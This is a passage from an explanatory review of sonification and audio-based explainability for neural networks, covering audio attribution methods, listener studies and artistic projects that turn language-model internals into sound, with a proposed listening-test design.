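The quality of the sound is not evidence of the quality of the relevance scores, so the scores need their own tests. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, computed relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation. Their dataset, AudioMNIST, has 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the English digits from zero to nine. One network received one-second waveforms of 8,000 samples and recognized the digit 92.5% of the time. The researchers then set 1% of the samples to zero.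 Accuracy fell to 92% when they picked the samples at random, to 85% when they picked the loudest and to 77% when they picked those with the highest relevance. The relevance scores therefore identified samples that the network needed, though picking samples by loudness alone also worked fairly well.

A second network used spectrograms to tell male from female speakers, and its relevance was mostly in the low frequencies. Becker and colleagues guessed that it relied on the pitch of the voice. They rescaled the frequencies so that men's recordings had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 96% to 20%, so the network usually gave the opposite answer. This is good evidence that the network used pitch, and the researchers got it from pictures and an intervention, without playing any sound.

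A 2023 version of the AudioMNIST study added audible heat maps and a test with people, and reported that the audible explanations were easier to interpret than the visual ones. That is plausible, but the visual explanations were a weak comparison, because most people can immediately tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one" by ear but can't do so from a waveform. The result supports replaying sounds to explain an audio model, but not turning other data into sound.

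Weighting a recording sample by sample can also create sounds that weren't in it. If the scores rise and fall smoothly 100 times a second over a pure tone of 440 Hz, the weighted recording contains extra tones at 340 and 540 Hz. A listener could mistake these for sounds the model relied on. In the waveform network, relevance fell mainly on samples of large magnitude, so the scores did change that quickly.

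### Separated instruments and learned masks

audioLIME, which Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer introduced in 2020, avoids this problem by choosing larger parts. It first runs a program that separates a recording into sources, such as the voice, the drums and the guitar of a song. It then applies LIME, switching off sources instead of removing words. Suppose a model labels a song "rock" with a probability of 0.80, which falls to 0.25 without the guitar but only to 0.70 without the drums. The guitar gets the highest score, and the user hears the guitar track.

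A good separation program makes the track sound good whether or not the score is right. The choice of sources also limits what audioLIME can find. If the model recognizes rock by the hiss of old recordings, and the hiss is spread over all the tracks, no single source will stand out. And like the broken sentences, a song without its guitar may be unlike anything in the training data.

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a second network to choose what to play. It takes the classifier's hidden layers as input and produces a mask M, which keeps some cells of the spectrogram X and removes the others. In simplified form, training minimizes

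λ₁ × surprisal(M × X) − λ₂ × surprisal((1 − M) × X) + λ₃ × size of M

Surprisal here is calculated for the label the classifier gave the whole recording, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose the label is "dog", and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 on the kept part and 0.1 on the removed part. With natural logarithms and both weights set to 1, the first two terms add up to about −2.2. If the probability on the removed part were 0.6, they would add up to only −0.4, because the mask would have left too much of the evidence for "dog" in the removed part.

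Many classifiers use a spectrogram with a compressed frequency axis, which can't be converted back into the original sound. Paissan and colleagues therefore apply the mask to an ordinary spectrogram, take the phase (the exact timing of each wave) from the original recording and convert the result back into audio, so the user hears a filtered version of that recording.

They tested the method, L-MAC, on a dataset with 50 kinds of environmental sound. In one test they mixed speech into the recordings and compared L-MAC with other methods, including Listen-to-Interpret, an older one that also produces sound:

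| Method | Share of the spectrogram kept | Same label from the kept part | More confident with the kept part alone | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 5% | 83% | 71% | 2.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 22% | 73% | 20% | 13.5% |
| Listen-to-Interpret | 16% | 18% | 2% | 29.5% |
| SHAP | 1% | 16% | 0% | 26.1% |

These are tests of sufficiency, and L-MAC does best although it keeps much less of the recording than Grad-CAM. SHAP is at a disadvantage because a map that keeps 1% of a recording can hardly preserve the label. More generally, the comparison favors L-MAC because it is trained to do almost exactly what the table measures. Apart from Listen-to-Interpret, which learns a different kind of explanation, the other methods were not trained to produce a mask that preserves the classifier's confidence.

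Two further checks are less prone to this problem. Paissan and colleagues removed the cells that L-MAC ranked highest, trained a new classifier on what was left and found that accuracy fell faster than when they removed random cells. The new classifier had learned from recordings with holes, so the holes alone can't explain the fall. They also repeated the random-weights check and found that L-MAC's masks lost focus as they randomized more of the classifier's layers, while Grad-CAM's maps barely changed.

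Playing a saliency map as sound doesn't correct its flaws. For instance, an engineer can use Guided Backpropagation to filter a recording, keeping only the frequencies and moments it highlights. If the highlighting hardly depends on the model's weights, the filtered recording may be clear and recognizable but would sound much the same for an untrained model.

### What the listeners rated

Fifteen people also listened to the explanations and rated from 0 to 100 how well each one matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted label. They knew the label, and Paissan and colleagues asked them to consider audio quality as well. For five mixtures of two sounds, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and the older method, Listen-to-Interpret, averaged 50.8. For four examples from Listen-to-Interpret's website, the averages were closer, at 59.1 and 55.1.

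Listeners would give a clean bark a high rating for "dog" even if the classifier had recognized the dog by the echo of a kennel, so the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Paissan and colleagues fine-tuned L-MAC to make some of its explanations sound more like the clean recording. The average rating for the mixtures rose from 64.0 to 67.2, but in their test on mixtures, the share of explanations that preserved the label fell from 81% to 74%. The gain in ratings is small for 15 listeners and may be due to chance, while some loss of faithfulness is expected when a second aim is added to the training.

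A better listening test would resemble Hase and Bansal's. Listeners would hear the explanation, then a new recording, and predict the classifier's label for it. Some of the new recordings should include either the bark or the kennel sounds, but not both.

### Listening to features inside a speech recognizer

All these methods replay parts of the input. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* points out that they don't explain in understandable terms what the hidden neurons encode. Sound can help with that too. Researchers at the University of Maryland studied the features of Jasper, a network that transcribes speech, by collecting the 20 half-second clips that activated each feature most. Anyone can play the clips and try to hear what they have in common.

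Features in the early layers responded to simple sounds, such as an "o". Many also responded mostly to men or mostly to women, so they apparently depended on the voice as well as the speech sound. Features in deeper layers responded to longer words and depended less on the speaker. To separate the effects of voice and speech sound, the researchers also averaged each feature's response to a word over many speakers before ranking the words.

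Listening probably made the male and female voices easy to notice, but the researchers confirmed the pattern by counting speakers and words and charting the counts. Like the top texts for an autoencoder feature, the clips are limited because they show only the strongest responses. At half a second, they are also too short to reveal a feature that responds to a whole phrase. Since nobody changed the features, the clips show what activated them but not how they affected Jasper's output.

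### Voices that explain an emotion

Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, tested whether explanations help people with a task. Their model recognizes eight emotions in recordings of actors who read neutral sentences, such as "kids are talking by the door". They recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a clip. Each participant heard 16 clips in the main part and judged the emotion without seeing the model's answer. They did this with one of five sets of explanations:

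| Explanation | Significantly better than none? |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Saliency, a colour bar under the words | No |
| Recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence with other emotions | No (p = 0.016) |
| These recordings, with cues in words | Yes (p = 0.0007) |
| Saliency, recordings and cues | No |

The cues in Zhang and Lim's study were short comparisons, such as "louder" or "similar pitch", for six properties of the voice. The study measured how much confidence participants placed in the correct emotion, and used a strict significance threshold of 0.005 because it involved many statistical comparisons. Participants rated the full set of explanations as more helpful than no explanation, but it didn't improve their answers, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

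The experiment didn't test whether sound explains better than pictures. It showed the saliency scores only as colours, so we don't know how an audible heat map would have done. The other recordings also contained different information. They let participants compare the clip with the same voice in another mood, which is the kind of contrast Miller recommends, and the cues told them what to listen for. In an earlier study with 14 participants, one person thought the colour bar showed how the tone of voice rose and fell, which suggests that even a simple display can need explaining.

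Zhang and Lim had built a generator to change a clip's emotion while altering the clip as little as necessary. But a classifier recognized the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the results, so they used real recordings instead. These weren't counterfactuals in the usual sense, so they didn't provide that kind of evidence about the model. Zhang and Lim also selected clips that the model had classified correctly, so participants could do well by getting better at recognizing emotions, without learning anything about the model. The recordings and cues helped with the task, but that doesn't show whether they were faithful to the model.

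### Turning a mole into sound

Because a photograph has no sound to replay, the system described in *Hearing Artificial Intelligence* (Winters, Kalra and Walker, 2019) sonifies values from inside the network. A doctor photographs a suspicious mole and hears a sonification of the values in the last layer before the output. Winters, Kalra and Walker developed three general kinds of design and tested them on seven novices, measuring sensitivity, specificity and improvement with practice. The novices were most accurate on average with a simple design, while a dermatologist preferred one that compressed the whole layer into a sound with fewer things to follow.

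This is only a pilot, with seven novices and one dermatologist, but the disagreement makes sense. If listeners only have to answer "malignant" or "benign", the best sound conveys the model's verdict and little else, so it gives no reason for the verdict. A doctor who wants to know why the model called a lesion malignant needs to hear more of the layer, which is harder. The values in the layer have no names, so even a doctor who hears that one of them is high can't tell whether it stands for an irregular border or a hair across the lens.

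Walker and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study, *Dermoscopy Diagnosis of Cancerous Lesions Utilizing Dual Deep Learning Algorithms*. One network classified magnified photographs of skin, and software turned its output into sound, which served mainly as input to a second machine-learning system. In a laboratory test with 482 biopsied lesions, the first network had an AUROC of 0.976 (guessing gives 0.5). The second system scored 0.931 on the raw sound and 0.988 on a spectrogram, which turns the sound back into a picture. The confidence intervals for 0.976 and 0.988 overlap.

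In a clinical study with 63 biopsies, a rule that combined both systems reached a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 91%. These are respectable figures for the combination, but they don't measure what a doctor learns from the sound. The sound also couldn't have added information about the mole, because software computed it from the network's values. A second system might still use those values better than the network's own last step does, but engineers could have given it the values directly. The EEG study is better evidence about hearing, because people listened to the sound in that study.

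### The proposal for sonified explanation

Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the most ambitious case for explaining AI by sound. They want sonified explanations for models of images, medical signals and other data as well as models of sound. They report no experiment, and the evidence is much better for some of the claims they rely on than for others.

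One claim is that sound reaches people whose eyes are busy, such as drivers and surgeons. The factory experiment supports this for monitoring, though its participants also had a screen. A surgeon warned by a sound still has to understand the reason for the warning, and none of the studies above tested explanations on people who were busy with another task. Schuller and colleagues also hope to help people with visual impairments, for whom sound may be the only alternative to speech. Whether it works well for them depends on the data.

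The proposal to replay sounds is better supported. Schuller and colleagues suggest separating a recording into sources and playing those that mattered to the classifier's output, as audioLIME does, and letting users hear similar or contrasting examples. Zhang and Lim's experiment supports the contrasting examples, at least when words accompany them. Schuller and colleagues also write that no explanation methods tailored to audio existed yet, overlooking audioLIME and a related 2017 method that scores blocks of a spectrogram.

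Their boldest claim is that people take in large amounts of information better by ear than by eye. They cite no experiment for it, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that even musicians lose count of more than about three simultaneous voices. They also suggest that biases in a dataset would be easier to notice by ear. Jasper gives this some support, since male and female voices are obvious in the clips. But for a table of loan decisions, someone would first have to choose sounds to represent the applicants' nationalities.

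Schuller and colleagues also argue that heat maps suit pictures but not bank transactions or signals from several sensors. That may be true, but it doesn't show that sound would explain them well. A transaction has an amount, a date and a recipient, and a designer would have to assign each to some property of a sound. Listeners would have to learn these assignments before they could understand the explanation, whereas they could understand a sentence such as "the payment was ten times your usual amount" without training.

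Schuller and colleagues acknowledge many of the gaps. They say there are no established benchmarks for comparing sonified explanations with visual ones, that suitable data are missing, and that the best combination of sound with other displays may be hard to find. They want tests against the best visual and textual explanations, with people of different ages and technical experience. The melanoma studies didn't provide such a test for images.

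### Replaying a sound and encoding a number

The closest equivalent to replaying a language model's input is reading it aloud. A program could read "The keys to the cabinet" and make each word louder in proportion to its attribution score, so that "keys" stood out. The listener would hardly need instructions. But stress already has a meaning in speech. "The KEYS to the cabinet" suggests a contrast, such as the keys and not the lock, which a listener could easily mistake for part of the explanation. Reading aloud also isn't sonification, because it uses speech.

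Models that accept sound are a special case because people can listen to their input. When Whisper transcribes noise as a fluent sentence, an attribution method could find the half-second that contributed most, and an engineer who played it would hear immediately that nobody was speaking. This is the kind of check that Fok and Weld recommend, since it is quick and requires no knowledge of the model. But it wouldn't tell her why the noise led to those particular words.

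A logit difference of 1.8 has no sound of its own, and neither do the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 hidden state, so a listener has to learn the code that turns them into sound. Training can help, as it did with the EEG recordings, but the rhythm of a seizure was already in that signal. A designer can't assume that a meaningful pattern in attention weights or hidden states will become one that people can hear.

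The two kinds of sound also differ in how easily a listener can notice a mistake. If an explanation for "dog" plays only traffic noise, something is clearly odd about either the explanation or the classifier. But if a program shuffles five attention weights before playing them, the tune is just as pleasant, and a listener could discover that the note for "keys" now belongs to "to" only by comparing the tune with the numbers.

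## Case reports: attempts to make language-model processing audible

Artists, students and programmers have turned several parts of neural networks into sound, from the gradients of a small image classifier to the hidden states of GPT-2. They usually describe their rule for making the sound but seldom test what listeners learn from it. A short search of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no controlled listening experiment on the internal values of a language model. The search didn't cover the full proceedings of ICAD and NIME, two conferences on auditory display and musical interfaces, so such an experiment may exist.

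### Listening to a network learn

During training, a program repeatedly measures a network's error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. The gradient gives the direction of the change, and its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures the gradient's size. When the norm grows out of control, training fails.

Perone (2019), in *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training*, played these norms while a network with four layers learned to recognize handwritten digits. At every training step, each layer produced one tone:

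frequency = 200 Hz + 100 Hz × gradient norm

Each tone lasts 10 milliseconds and a 20-millisecond silence follows each set of four, so 200 steps take about 12 seconds. Perone made five clips with different settings. Three of them differ only in the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. At the highest rate, the pitch rises sharply and training breaks down. Because the other settings stayed the same, these three clips are good evidence that the learning rate caused the failure, though a line chart of the same norms would be equally good evidence.

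The rule has a fault that could lead a listener to mistake the worst moment of a training run for the calmest. A norm of 0.5 gives 250 Hz and a norm of 5 gives 700 Hz, but the sound files hold 44,100 samples a second and can't represent frequencies above 22,050 Hz, so higher frequencies play as lower ones. A norm of 438 should give 44,000 Hz, but it plays at 100 Hz, which is lower than the tone for a norm of zero.

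Perone reports no listening test. One reader, a blind engineer who works on neural networks, commented that a screen reader already reads the training figures aloud. The engineer expected tones to give a better sense of what was happening, with the spoken numbers as a check. This is one person's expectation, but it describes a real use for sonification, since a blind engineer can't use a chart instead.

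Lyu, Li and Wang, in *AIive* (2021), took a similar idea into virtual reality. Their network sorts pictures of faces and appears as glowing spheres joined by lines. After each pass through the training data, its accuracy and error set the pitch of two tones, which the user can hear in separate ears, with accuracy in the right and error in the left. A higher pitch therefore means better performance in one ear but worse performance in the other. Dragging a sphere changes its weights, so the user can intervene in the network and listen for a position where the accuracy tone is high. Lyu and colleagues planned to study whether the system helps people learn how training works, but hadn't done so when they described it.

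In a project that fabriziofesta describes on the forum of IRCAM, a French institute for music research, a listener's EEG influences how a neural network learns, and the network's weights control images and sound. A change in the sound could then come from the data or from the listener's state of mind, and the listener couldn't tell which from the sound alone.

### Surprisal as a melody

Surprisal is easier to play than most quantities in a language model because there is one value per token and the tokens already have an order. One possible rule is

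frequency = 220 Hz × 2^(bits/4)

| Example | Probability | Surprisal | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 0.74 bits | 250 Hz |
| "is" after the same text | 0.10 | 3.32 bits | 391 Hz |
| A much less likely word | 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 696 Hz |

Four bits raise the pitch by an octave, so halving a probability raises the pitch by three semitones. A listener who could identify the frequency could calculate the probability as (220/frequency)⁴, which gives 0.10 for 391 Hz. Judging that note one semitone too high would give 0.08, which is close enough for many purposes.

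Playing "are" and then "is" also lets a listener hear the contrast between them. The two notes are about 7.8 semitones apart, which represents their logit difference of 1.8.

The listener can recover the model's confidence from the pitch, but not its cause. "Is" plays at 391 Hz whether the model tracked the subject or matched the verb to the first noun. A high note can come from a grammatical error, a rare surname or a correct word with several good synonyms. Mistakes can also produce low notes. If a model gives a false date a probability of 0.60, the date plays at 250 Hz, the same pitch as a correct "are".

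*Surprisal Calculator WM 7±2* is a web tool based on the same idea. A user types a sentence, a small language model supplies the surprisals, and the tool plays higher notes for more surprising words. The user can choose the instrument and the musical scale. Fitting the notes to a scale makes the result more tuneful but less exact. For example, if the frequencies in the table were rounded to a scale with five notes per octave, each note would cover 0.8 bits on average, so two words could share a note even if one was 1.7 times as probable as the other.

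The tool also works in reverse. The user types the beginning of a sentence and plays a melody, and the tool continues the text with words whose surprisal matches the notes. Its makers suggest trying "Jingle Bells" and say that good melodies tend to generate good sentences, because both balance repetition with variety. They report no test of this claim. A simple test would compare the text generated from "Jingle Bells" with text generated from the same notes in random order.

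Because users can edit the sentence, they can also run small experiments without programming. With the invented probabilities from earlier, replacing "keys" with "key" would lower the note for "is" from 391 to 254 Hz and raise the note for "are" from 250 to 414 Hz. "Are" would then have the higher note instead of "is", which is evidence that the noun affects the verb.

Pitch may not be the best way to convey uncertainty. In *Sounds Uncertain* (2026), participants designed sounds that felt uncertain or neutral to accompany a chart of temperature forecasts. These designs are intended as a source of hypotheses, so researchers still need to test whether listeners understand them.

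### Sixteen numbers out of 768

Kyi's *LLM Sonification* uses principal component analysis to reduce hidden states to a playable number of notes. The program runs GPT-2 on about 1,000 varied sentences, stores the hidden states, and finds the 16 directions in each layer along which they vary most. For a new prompt, it measures how far each hidden state lies along these directions and turns the results into notes for electronic instruments.

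The program uses 13 layers, counting the lists of numbers that enter GPT-2's first layer along with the outputs of its 12 layers. In the smallest GPT-2, that makes 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers per token, of which the program keeps 13 × 16 = 208, or about 2%.

This doesn't mean that it keeps only 2% of the variation. If λ₁ is the variance along the first direction, λ₂ the variance along the second and so on, then for each layer

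share of variance kept = (λ₁ + … + λ₁₆) / (λ₁ + … + λ₇₆₈)

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that are always equal, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) or (5, 5). One component is enough to rebuild both exactly, so it keeps all of the variance with half as many numbers. If the two numbers varied independently and by the same amount, one component would keep only half of the variance. The share of variance that 16 components keep therefore depends on how strongly GPT-2's 768 numbers are related, and it has to be measured.

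Even keeping a large share of the variance could leave out what a listener wants to know. Suppose the first of two independent numbers is equally often −10 and 10, and the second is equally often −1 and 1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so keeping only the first number preserves 99% of the variance. If the second number determines whether the model outputs "are" or "is", music made from the first number alone contains no information about the verb. Principal component analysis can't prevent this, because it chooses directions without using the model's output.

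### Bells and chords in virtual reality

The most detailed account of such a project is *Dialog* (Füllemann, 2025), a master's thesis from Zurich University of the Arts. It describes a virtual room in which a user talks to Qwen3, a small open model. Each token of the conversation appears as a coloured sphere, rings a bell and shifts a chord. The user moves a hand up or down to select the layer that supplies the hidden states. The user's movements also produce cello and koto sounds, so some of the music is unrelated to the model.

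To make a bell, the program treats the hidden state as a short sound wave, calculates its strongest frequencies, and plays a pure tone for each. Eight summary figures from a similar calculation set the pitch and strength of the chord's four voices. The program rounds the pitches to a fixed set of notes and smooths the chord over the last few seconds.

As with audification, the sound depends on the arbitrary order of the numbers in a hidden state. Different states can also produce the same bell. For example, the lists (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both contain all frequencies in equal strength, so a listener couldn't tell them apart, although they might make different words more likely.

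Within one model, similar hidden states give similar sounds, so a repeated sound can be a clue that the hidden states are similar. Füllemann noticed that punctuation marks sounded alike in some layers, and that in layer 19 the melody always rose through the notes B, C and D at the end of a sentence. Comparing the hidden states directly would test both impressions, and the second might lead to a finding about how the model represents the end of a sentence.

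Some of the variety in the music comes from the designer's choices. Füllemann writes that mapping the values more directly to pitch and tone colour made listening nauseating. He also rejected a standard method for reducing hidden states, though he considered it more precise, because his own method gave more varied chords. Both decisions are sensible for a composer, but they mean that an interesting chord change doesn't necessarily reflect an interesting change in the model.

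Thirteen people tried an unfinished version, and 11 of them filled in a form. They mostly found it pleasant and calm. Nine didn't notice how their own movements affected the sound, and eight paid little attention to the model's answers. Five felt that the model had a character, and three of them felt sorry for it, partly because of its tone of voice and its laborious reasoning about simple questions. The voice came from a separate speech program, so its tone wasn't evidence about Qwen3.

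Füllemann didn't test whether participants learned anything about the model from the bells or chords. He writes that he moved from explaining AI towards a more artistic aim. He also doubts that his earlier version, which played BERT's hidden states, gives valuable new insight into the model, because listeners can remember only so many chords.

### Music from mock data

*LLM Forest Orchestra* turns a language model's hidden states and attention patterns into music for several instruments. Its maker compares the model's layers to the fungal networks that connect trees. Users choose a scale and a set of instruments, and can download the result to edit in other music software. They can use data from either the full model or "mock latents", stand-in values that let the program run on an ordinary computer.

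Mock data is convenient for a demonstration, and it shows why a pleasing sound is not evidence about a model. Random notes on a five-note scale rarely clash badly, and well-chosen instruments make them sound better. A listener who enjoys a piece made from mock data is responding to the scale and the instruments, and may enjoy a piece made from real hidden states for the same reasons.

This is also a problem for an idea that Yu (2026) proposes to explore in *Listening to Black Boxes*. Yu, an undergraduate with a research fellowship, plans to assign the internal values of neural networks to pitch, loudness and tone colour. He points out that the repeated layers of a language model give its values a natural order in time. He also asks whether a model that works well might sound beautiful, as many patterns in nature look beautiful.

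One could test this by having listeners rate music from the same network at several stages of training, without telling them which stage was which. The designer would have to use the same rule for making the sound at every stage and choose it before hearing the results, or he might keep adjusting it until the trained network sounded best. If the ratings rose with training, one would still need to find out why. Training might simply make neighbouring values more alike, and listeners might prefer the smoother melodies that result.

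### The sounds of a coding agent

*Sonifying AI Work* describes thear, a program that plays sounds while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is working. When the assistant uses a tool, thear plays a short percussive sound. When the assistant writes a file, a filter changes with the file's size. When the assistant finishes a task, thear plays a long echo. The program uses a record of the assistant's actions and none of the model's internal values.

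Its maker wanted to stay aware of the work without watching the screen, and finds it fun. The factory experiment with the forest soundscape gives some support for using sound to stay aware in this way. *SonOpt* (2022) presents a tool for hearing the progress of optimization algorithms and recommends combining sound with a visual display. It cites a study in which experts preferred monitoring a process with both rather than with either one alone.

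Sonifying a model's actions may be more useful for alerting users to unexpected behavior than sonifying its hidden states. A programmer who asked only for advice but heard the model writing a series of files would know to look at the screen. But a correct change and a harmful one sound the same if the files are equally large, and the sound doesn't explain why the model made the change.

### One pixel for every weight

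Pictures can include far more numbers than sound can. Ben Swift's *LLM Brainscan* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2026) shows every parameter of a small language model as it trains in an exhibition. The model has roughly 30 million parameters, and each gets one pixel on a screen of 7,680 × 4,320 pixels, or about 33 million. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and larger values are brighter. A strip at the bottom shows the text the model is generating, with each token coloured by the model's confidence in it.

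Playing 30 million values at ten notes a second would take almost five weeks. A picture is better for showing everything at once, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 48,000 of these screens.

Showing every weight also doesn't explain what the model does. According to Swift, the weights settle into a visible structure within the first day and then change little. The text keeps improving all week, from a blank strip to half-formed words to fluent prose. The weight changes that made the prose fluent were apparently too small or scattered to stand out, so a visitor could learn more about the model's progress from the text than from the millions of pixels above it.

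Swift says that watching the weights live can reveal patterns that a chart of the error would not show, such as parts of the network learning at different speeds. This is plausible, and an engineer could check it by plotting the average weight change in each part. He does not report testing what visitors notice.

### The five questions

None of these projects states a reason for a particular output, so the most one can ask under faithfulness is whether the sound accurately represents its data. The table covers this and the questions about contrast and intervention:

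| Project | Does the sound match its data? | Is there a contrast? | Is there an intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perone | Yes, except for very large gradients | Between learning rates | Perone changed the learning rate |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes, for accuracy and error | Before and after a change | The user changes weights or settings |
| *Surprisal Calculator WM 7±2* | Yes, apart from fitting notes to a scale | If the user tries both words | The user edits the sentence |
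| Kyi | For 208 of 9,984 numbers per token | Not built in | Not built in |
| Füllemann | Partly, since different states can sound alike | Not built in | None on the model's internal values |
| *LLM Forest Orchestra* | Only in full-model mode, after fitting notes to a scale | Not built in | Not built in |
| Yu | Depends on the design | Possible between stages of training | Depends on the design |
| thear | Yes, for the recorded actions | No | No |

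The first three projects do best because someone changes an input, a setting or a weight and then hears the result. They also play simple quantities, at most a few values at a time. The projects that use hidden states get closer to the model's inner workings, but so far they only observe them. They could add an intervention by playing the grid of recovered shares from a patching experiment instead of the hidden states.

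The other two questions, about understanding and usefulness, have to be tested with listeners. Füllemann's participants described their experience but didn't answer questions about the model. Given the limits of hearing, probably nobody could follow 16 components in 13 layers at once in Kyi's music, though a listener might recognize a change in the overall texture. thear seems the most likely to be useful in daily work, because a programmer needs to recognize only three kinds of event.

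### What music can do without explaining

Most of these projects were not meant to pass such a test, and they can succeed in other ways. In *dit dah delta token*, Shepardson and Magnusson (2025) present a musical performance in which a language model and a music model jointly write a text in Morse code. Each short or long signal has to be plausible under both models, so the program chooses it by multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to 1.

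Suppose the language model gives a short signal a probability of 0.9 and a long one 0.1, while the music model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives about 0.69 for the short signal and 0.31 for the long one. The performers can also adjust how much influence each model has. The probabilities determine both the rhythm and the words, rather than only supplying data for a display.

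The performers noticed that the music model tended to produce simple rhythms and often shifted the text towards the letter "h", which is four short signals in Morse code, until the two models produced almost nothing else. At other times the language model continued a text for a long while without a steady rhythm. Shepardson and Magnusson find these failures interesting and funny, and describe their aim as recovering "a space for absurdity and play". They don't claim to explain either model, so it would be unfair to criticize the piece for not doing so.

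Exploration also has practical value. Someone who has typed a few sentences into *Surprisal Calculator WM 7±2* may understand surprisal better than someone who has only read the formula. A composer who spends months listening to one layer may notice a pattern that nobody thought to look for, as Füllemann perhaps did with the rising melody in layer 19. Both claims would be easy to check, the first with a classroom experiment and the second with a few lines of code.

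### A fair listening test

*Singing Materials* (2026) is a recent precedent for a listening test with technical data. In the test, 26 people judged the stiffness of materials from sounds based on phonons, which are vibrations in a solid. They didn't know the exact rule, but the researchers had told them that stiffer materials have phonons of higher frequency. Accuracy was high with every version of the sound. This is encouraging, but a vibration already has a frequency and a hidden state doesn't, so participants in a test with a language model might need more preparation.

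The first part of such a test should establish whether people can hear anything that the model has learned. In each trial, a participant would read a sentence and hear two tunes of equal length, one made from that sentence and one from another. The participant would then choose the tune that belonged to the sentence. In 20 trials, the probability of getting at least 15 right by guessing is

21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

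The denominator, 2²⁰, is the number of possible sequences of right and wrong answers, and the numerator is the number of those sequences with 15 or more right answers.

Participants could score well just by matching repeated notes to repeated words. Hidden states depend on the input tokens even in an untrained model, so a repeated word tends to produce similar notes each time. The experimenters should therefore run the same trials using a copy of the model with random weights, as in the check for saliency maps, and give both sets of tunes the same range of pitch and loudness. Only a higher score with the trained model would show that people heard something it had learned.

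A second control would shuffle the notes of a tune among the tokens. The shuffled version would have the same notes as the original, so participants couldn't identify the original by its number of high notes. For surprisal, this would test whether they could hear which words the model assigned low probability.

Twenty trials are too few to draw conclusions about individual listeners. If 30 people guessed on every trial, there would be a 47% chance that at least one got 15 or more right. Someone who could pick the right tune 70% of the time would get 15 or more right in only about 42% of such tests. It would be better to analyse everyone's answers together, using a method chosen in advance that allows for differences between listeners.

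The second part should compare sound with a plot of the same numbers in a useful task, such as finding mistakes in model-written text. One group would see only the text, one would also see a line chart of surprisal, one would hear the surprisals as notes, and one would hear shuffled notes as a control. The groups given a chart or notes should all get the same amount of training and time per text.

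*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) has an experimental design that would suit a test of language-model sonification for people who can't look at a screen. Participants tried to detect a speech recognizer's mistakes by listening to a synthetic voice read its output. The voice read at normal speed, slowly throughout, slowly only when the recognizer had low confidence, or with a beep when confidence was low. The always-slow version is an important control because slower speech might help even without information about confidence.

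In earlier work the paper also cites, sighted listeners missed about half of the recognizer's mistakes at 200 words a minute. In another study, blind participants identified 42% of the mistakes and sighted participants 38%. The difference wasn't significant, although the blind participants had far more experience with synthetic speech. A test of language-model sounds should include both blind and sighted listeners.

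The texts should also contain mistakes that the model made with high confidence. These have low notes, so the sound might make listeners less suspicious of them and cancel out any gain in finding the mistakes with high notes. The experimenters should report how many mistakes of each kind listeners found and how often they flagged a correct passage.

To test whether sound also helps people understand the model, the experimenters could play the notes for several sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" and ask which verb the model would prefer after "Beside the keys the cabinet". These notes might be the same whether the model followed the subject or the first noun. Participants would therefore do better if they could change a noun and hear which verb then had the lower note.
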